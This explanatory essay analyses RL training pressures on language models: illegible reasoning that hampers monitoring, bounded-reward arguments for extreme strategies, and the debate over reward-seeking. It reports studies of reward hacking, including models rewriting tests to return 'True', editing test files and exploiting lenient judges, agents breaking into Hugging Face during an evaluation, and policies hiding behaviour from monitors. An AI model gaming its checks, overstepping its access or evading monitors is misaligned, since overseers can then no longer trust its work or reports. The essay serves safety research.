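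Such drift was rare and appeared mainly in long or fast training, such as when Qwen3-0.6B trained for more than twice the usual budget or at twice the learning rate. The most extreme cases came from runs with an added reward for length. In two of three such runs, Qwen3-4B stopped boxing its answers, and strict accuracy ended at 16.5% and 7.7% while lenient accuracy stayed high.

Retraining on the strict checker removed the problem. None of 204 evaluations on Qwen3-4B and none of 1,584 on Qwen3-0.6B showed any drift. Keeping the box did not lower accuracy, and the models dropped it only when the reward didn't require it.

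But "drift" may not describe the cause. A length reward gives boxed and unboxed answers different rewards, so those two runs probably involved selection. Even without a length reward, GRPO software that averages the loss within each answer favours shorter right answers in groups that contain both right and wrong ones, and leaving out the box saves a few tokens. Repeated runs without length bias would help show whether models also stop boxing answers by chance.

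### Reasoning text that becomes harder to read

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can vary even more freely than the answer's format. A checker that scores only the final answer gives the same reward whether the reasoning is clear prose, private shorthand or the gibberish from the sail-problem run. Developers use this text to monitor what a model is doing, which is harder when the text is unreadable.

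Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measure language drift as the KL divergence from human text to the model's text. They prove that a model's expected reward can rise or stay level at every step of training while its language drifts without limit. Supervised training on fixed examples bounds the drift, because a model that moves too far from human language must also move away from its examples. The result about reward shows only that the reward permits unlimited drift, because it covers every possible sequence of models whose reward never falls, including sequences that gradient descent would never produce.

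They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning, so this doesn't show that good performance requires unreadable reasoning. Suppose people get a question wrong 10% of the time, and a model writes exactly like them except that it makes fewer mistakes. Its drift is 0.37 if it fails once in a thousand attempts and 1.06 if it fails once in a million. The drift grows without limit as mistakes disappear, even if the reasoning stays perfectly readable.

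Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. They reply that human-like reasoning would normally lead to a wrong answer on problems too hard for people, so a model that wrote such reasoning and then answered correctly would be using the words with a different meaning. This is reasonable for very hard problems, but it leaves open how much readability a model must give up in practice.

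In their experiments, language drifted more under reinforcement learning than under supervised training when the starting model couldn't already do the task. Separate runs from the same model and data also developed different ways of writing. Since these models were still learning something new, the experiments don't measure what happens while the reward stays at its maximum.

### Where drift and selection look the same

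Differences between runs seem to suggest drift, though selection could also produce them. If one style were best, selection would push every run toward it. But many private shorthands could be equally useful, so chance might decide which one a model starts to use, and selection might then reinforce it because it helps.

Another clue is whether the odd text helps the model perform. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, which found that removing illegible passages from the reasoning of advanced models considerably lowered their performance. The passages were useful by the time of the test, but they may still have arisen by chance. Later training could have taught the models to rely on them, just as output weights adapt to a drifting hidden layer and then fail if someone freezes them while the layer keeps drifting.

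Restoring readability should also lower performance if selection made the reasoning hard to read, but barely affect it if drift did. The evidence is mixed. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller, a penalty for mixing languages made the text easier to read but lowered performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model that completely stopped reasoning in the requested language when only accuracy earned a reward. Adding a reward for language consistency restored the requested language without reducing accuracy.

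The second case looks more like drift, but it also resembles selection because the change has a consistent direction. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes reasoning as reverting to the model's dominant language during GRPO training. GRPO tends to reinforce whichever correct answers are already common, which could cause this reversion even if the dominant language gives no advantage in accuracy. The paper's GRPO recipe has no KL penalty, so no term in the loss pulls the reasoning back towards the language the original model used.

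To separate the causes, researchers could take a model that already solves its training problems, train several copies with different random seeds, and discard every group that contains a mistake. If the reward is right-or-wrong and the loss has no other terms, the copies' text should stop changing once Adam's momentum fades. Researchers could then restore the groups with mistakes, or add random checker errors, and compare how far and in which directions the copies move. None of these language-model studies made that comparison.

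## Whether the remaining pressure favours extreme strategies

Drift moves a model among strategies that earn the same reward, so it doesn't favour drastic ones. Selection might favour them, because if a drastic strategy succeeds slightly more often than an ordinary one, it earns slightly more on average, even when no single attempt can earn more than 1. The old safety argument about bounded scores depends on this small difference.

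### A cauldron and a score that stops at 1

*Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a hypothetical artificial agent that has to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. If its score rises with the amount of water, the agent floods the workplace, because 4,000 buckets score higher than four. If the designer instead gives a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for anything less, flooding scores no higher than filling. But the agent still can't be certain of success, because something might remove the water. It could raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, so this extreme plan has the higher expected score.

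Banning one extreme plan may only lead to another. If the designer forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms, the agent can build helpers that move the rest. Yudkowsky offers this as a hypothesis about advanced agents, which search through many more plans than their designers can foresee.

A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, for example any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the room also meets that threshold, so some other part of the agent's reasoning has to choose among the acceptable plans. According to Yudkowsky, one maximizing step anywhere in the process could be enough to make the agent choose the flood.

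Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer able to rewrite its own code has a reason to become a maximizer. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, so becoming one is an easy way to reach a threshold. A reader of the post supplied an example in which the satisficer's threshold is an expected 9 paperclips. A game show starts with a coin toss, and the loser gets 8 paperclips. The winner can take 9 or refuse and get 10. A satisficer that wins takes the 9, so before the toss it expects 8.5, which is below its threshold. A maximizer that wins refuses the 9 and gets 10, so before the toss it expects 9. The satisficer can therefore meet its threshold by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

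The example works only if the agent judges one move at a time. An agent that chose its whole strategy in advance would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't have to rewrite anything. Other readers pointed out that an agent whose score stops rising at the threshold is already maximizing a bounded score, and Armstrong agreed. A right-or-wrong reward is also a bounded score. Later proposals, such as *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, instead have the agent aim for a target expected value, so a plan with a 99.9% chance of success would miss a target of 99%.

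### What a gradient does with the same choice

Yudkowsky's agent can choose a plan it has never tried, whereas policy-gradient training can directly reinforce only what the policy samples.

Suppose an ordinary strategy succeeds 99% of the time and an extreme one 99.9%, and the policy uses the extreme one with probability q. The average reward is 0.99 + 0.009q, so the extreme strategy has an average advantage of 0.009(1 − q). Multiplying this by its probability gives the average push:

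0.009 × q(1 − q).

The table follows the exact gradient in very small steps, with t again the number of steps times the learning rate.

| Starting share of the extreme strategy | Average push | t until it reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 9 × 10^(−9) | 110 million |
| One in 10,000 | 9 × 10^(−7) | 1.1 million |
| 1% | 0.00009 | 12,000 |
| 10% | 0.0008 | 1,500 |

An extreme strategy that starts at 10% takes about as long as the two-answer model took to climb from 0.1% accuracy to 50%. One that starts at one in a million takes about 100,000 times as long.

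The sail-problem run would have had about an 87% chance of never reinforcing a one-in-a-million extreme strategy. With about two million rollouts, it would have sampled the strategy about twice. GRPO would reinforce the strategy only in a group that also contains a failure. With groups of eight and 99% accuracy, at least one of the other seven answers fails 6.8% of the time.

The remaining failure rate also limits the push. If a strategy succeeds 99% of the time, an extreme one can raise the success rate by at most 0.01, so the average push can't exceed 0.0025, even when the model uses each strategy half the time. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which multiplies these figures by about 2.6 for groups of eight.

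A policy could reach an extreme strategy gradually. It might first learn to check its work once, then twice, then many times, with success rates of 99.9%, 99.99% and 99.999%. If each new habit starts at a share of 10%, it always gets sampled, but its advantage is a tenth of the previous habit's. The three steps would therefore take t ≈ 1,500, 15,000 and 150,000, each ten times as long as the last.

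Meanwhile, the ordinary strategy may improve. In the two-answer model, its failure rate falls roughly as 1/t, which takes away the extreme strategy's advantage. Suppose the ordinary strategy fails 1% of the time at t = 100 and keeps improving at this rate, while the extreme one never fails and starts with a 10% share. By t = 1,000,000, the extreme strategy's share has risen to only about 28%. If the ordinary strategy had kept failing 1% of the time, the extreme one would have taken over almost completely. Extreme strategies therefore have the best chance when failures come from outside the model, such as server crashes or human interference, because the model can't learn to avoid them by doing the ordinary task better.

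A KL penalty holds back rare strategies most. If outside events cause the failures, the best policy under a penalty with β = 0.001 multiplies the odds of the extreme strategy by e^(0.009/0.001) ≈ 8,100. A strategy that starts with a share of one in a million can therefore reach only 0.8%, however long training lasts, while one that starts at 10% can reach 99.9%. Dividing by the standard deviation weakens this limit.

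These calculations treat each strategy as a separate choice. But a real network might learn to use a rare strategy on one task because training rewarded a related behaviour on another, so the figures for very rare strategies could be far too low.

### The dispute over whether reward is the target

A trained model might also choose extreme plans on its own, if training has taught it to seek reward. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training will not generally produce reward optimizers, meaning agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the routines that recognize rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later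 learn that a person gives the reward by pressing a button, but it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so it has no particular reason to seize the button.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want high reward. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, but it didn't produce people who care mainly about that. Selection for reward also selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

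Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered that there is strong reason to expect gradient descent to find a policy with a lower loss. A model that understands its situation and picks actions it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform one that only tries to complete the task. The two behave identically only if the reward is perfect, and real rewards rarely are. Christiano agreed that gradient descent doesn't find the best possible policy, but he saw no specific reason why it would miss the reward-seeking one.

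The push formula shows where the two sides differ. When seeking reward and completing the task lead to the same answers, neither has an advantage, so training doesn't favour either. This supports Turner's point about selection. Suppose instead that the grader wrongly rewards a shortcut on one task in 100, where honest work would fail, and that 1% of the model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader. That reasoning has an average advantage of about 0.01, and the push towards it is about 0.0001. This supports Christiano, provided that the model already reasons about the grader sometimes.

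Language models probably know about reward before reinforcement learning begins, because they read about rewards and graders in pretraining. Turner's essay explicitly leaves out the effect of pretraining, and Turner has since come to consider reward optimization more likely, partly because of pretraining. A note added in 2023 also limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as GRPO and PPO, which adjust a policy directly without planning ahead in a model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms.

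Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned language models on invented documents that changed what the models believed a grader would reward. They then measured which side the models took when the grader's preferences conflicted with what users or developers wanted. The tendency to side with the grader grew during reinforcement learning. The average shift towards the grader was 33% in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86% in a version deliberately taught to exploit its rewards.

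This counts against the strongest reading of Turner's argument, that beliefs about reward will have little effect on what trained models do. But the models may follow the grader because its preferences usually indicate what a good answer looks like, rather than because they value reward for its own sake.

### Goals that remain when the gradient is gone

When the reward term vanishes, what the model has learned stays in its weights. Suppose a model has learned to compare plans and pick the one most likely to succeed. It will choose a plan with a 99.9% chance of success over one with a 99% chance whenever it thinks of both, even if it has never tried the more reliable plan. Neither factor in the push formula limits this choice. The original argument applies in full to such a model, and with a zero gradient, the reward no longer corrects it.

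A stable training run shows only that the reward is no longer changing the model's goals, which may still be extreme. A model with extreme goals and one that stops as soon as the task is done could look exactly the same during training if their answers succeed equally often.

Habits learned from a flawed reward can also spread beyond the training tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compares training runs in which models learned to exploit their rewards with runs in which they didn't. Misaligned behaviour on separate tests rose clearly when the exploitation began, but didn't rise in runs without it. The rise was smaller when the training prompts described the exploits as acceptable, so the spread seems to depend on how a model interprets its exploits as well as on the reward it gets for them.

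In July 2026, in the most dramatic recent example of extreme behaviour, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites the incident as a reason to doubt that developers can close every loophole in advance. The incident shows how far trained agents may go, but not whether a nearly perfect training reward contributed.

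### When the grader pays for exploits

The calculation so far assumed that full reward means success. In reward hacking, a policy earns high reward without completing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that training reinforces this behaviour just as it would a real solution.

Training reinforces an exploit much more strongly on problems that the model can't solve. Suppose the policy uses an exploit in 5% of its attempts and the exploit always earns full reward. If honest attempts succeed half the time, the average push towards the exploit is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.024. If honest attempts succeed 99% of the time, the push is about 0.0005, or one-fiftieth as strong.

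Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested something close to this formula. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on maths problems, with other language models as judges. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before training, Lyu and colleagues recorded the exposure of each of 14 such patterns, defined as how often the policy produced the pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

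In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit its judge, and in all 12 the first pattern to take off was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was the first to take off in only six of those runs. No pattern took off if it started with fewer than 1.92 accepted answers out of 256 per step.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easier ones with a solve rate of about 76%. An accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems as on the easier ones. Lyu and colleagues' formula gives an advantage of only 0.09 at an acceptance rate of 99%, compared with up to 2.0 on the hard problems. This supports the idea that the remaining failure rate limits the pressure, although the two sets of problems also came from different sources.

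The same study contains a small-scale version of the reliability argument. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues taught the policy two exploits, a common one that the judge accepted 61% or 69% of the time and a rarer one that it accepted 90% or 86% of the time. The common exploit always became frequent first. In three runs, the more reliable one replaced it by step 300. In the fourth, the policy had stopped producing the more reliable exploit, and the common one remained. Training moved towards greater reliability only while the policy still sampled the more reliable exploit. The gap in reliability was 17 to 29 percentage points, far more than the 0.9 points in the example above.

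Lyu and colleagues had to plant the exploits, because the original policy produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and no exploit became common within 300 steps without planting. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar result for a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which began to exploit its reward only after supervised training on examples of such behaviour. Its exploitation rate then peaked at about 96%. It always rewrote the test to return "True", which guarantees success. But the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, by changing the target number to one it could reach.

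Coding agents need less help to find shortcuts. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that, before its developers added defences, agents read the project's version history, which can contain the correct fix, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. They also edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that retrieved a fix from the version history and, another time, copied a finished implementation from a build folder. These shortcuts save effort, and most are far less drastic than flooding a workplace. Editing the tests comes closest to the original argument, because the agent takes control of what counts as success.

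Flawed tests are common enough to matter. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) searched for tasks that accept a wrong solution. It found 23 among 100 sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, nine among 112 in DeepSWE and two among 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. The attacker had only one attempt per task, so the true numbers could be higher.

### Unsolved tasks in the same training run

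Developers usually add harder tasks as a model learns to solve the old ones, so the overall failure rate may never get close to zero. Because the same weights control the model's behaviour on every task, a habit that helps on the hard ones can spread to the rest.

Suppose 90% of the tasks are nearly solved, and an extreme strategy raises success on them from 99% to 99.9%. On the other 10%, it raises success from 20% to 50%. If the policy is equally likely to use the strategy on every task, its average advantage while it is still rare is

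0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.038.

This is about four times the advantage on the solved tasks alone, and nearly 80% of it comes from the hard tasks. Dynamic sampling raises the hard tasks' share further, because it drops most groups from the solved tasks. The model could then adopt the strategy even where it hardly helps. But if it can tell the two kinds of task apart, it may learn to use the strategy only on the hard ones.

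Deng and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They collected 325 training runs on programming problems with two known loopholes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Their simulator, fitted to a few of these runs, lets the outcome on one problem change the model's behaviour on others. For unseen training recipes, it predicted when exploits would make up half of all attempts, with an error of 11.3% in the median step. This accuracy suggests that the simulator captures something real about how exploits spread, but it doesn't prove that each part of it is correct.

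Ordering the problems from easy to hard made exploitation worse, and so did sampling more answers per problem. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to find orderings of the same problems that allowed 96.6% more training before exploitation took over.

Deng and colleagues also found that a higher initial rate of exploitation didn't necessarily lead to an earlier takeover. This seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues' result because the two studies measured different things. Lyu and colleagues predicted which of several exploits would win within a run, using a measure that included how often the judge accepted each one. Deng and colleagues compared takeover times across recipes with different problem orders, learning rates and group sizes.

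Researchers could test the mixed case more precisely by starting with a model that always solves one set of tasks. They could give it access to a strategy that takes more effort but is slightly more reliable, then add unsolved tasks on which that strategy helps a lot. If the model began to use the strategy on the solved tasks too, the pressure from the unsolved tasks would have spread through the shared weights.

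### Costs that the reward leaves out

A strategy can be extreme without cheating. An agent that makes a nightly backup might reserve ten servers in case nine of them fail. The backup is genuine and the reward is correct. But the reward doesn't include the cost of the servers, so the push towards this strategy is the same whether they cost ten dollars or ten million.

The advantage of greater reliability can't exceed the remaining failure rate, so a modest reward penalty on the extreme strategy would cancel it. In the running example, any penalty above 0.009 is enough. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even smaller penalties would be effective, as small length penalties are. With groups of eight and an even split between the strategies, a penalty of 0.001 pushes away from the extreme strategy about 70 times as hard as the extra reliability pushes towards it.

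But this only works for side effects that the developers thought of and can measure, and the agent in Yudkowsky's story gets around this kind of rule. The studies above mostly count exploits and wrong answers. They provide little evidence about honest solutions with harmful side effects, so the argument that training pushes towards such solutions rests mainly on calculation. Measuring side effects with a second model is also risky. Deng and colleagues warn that when developers build a monitor into the reward, the policy may learn to hide its behaviour from the monitor instead of giving it up.
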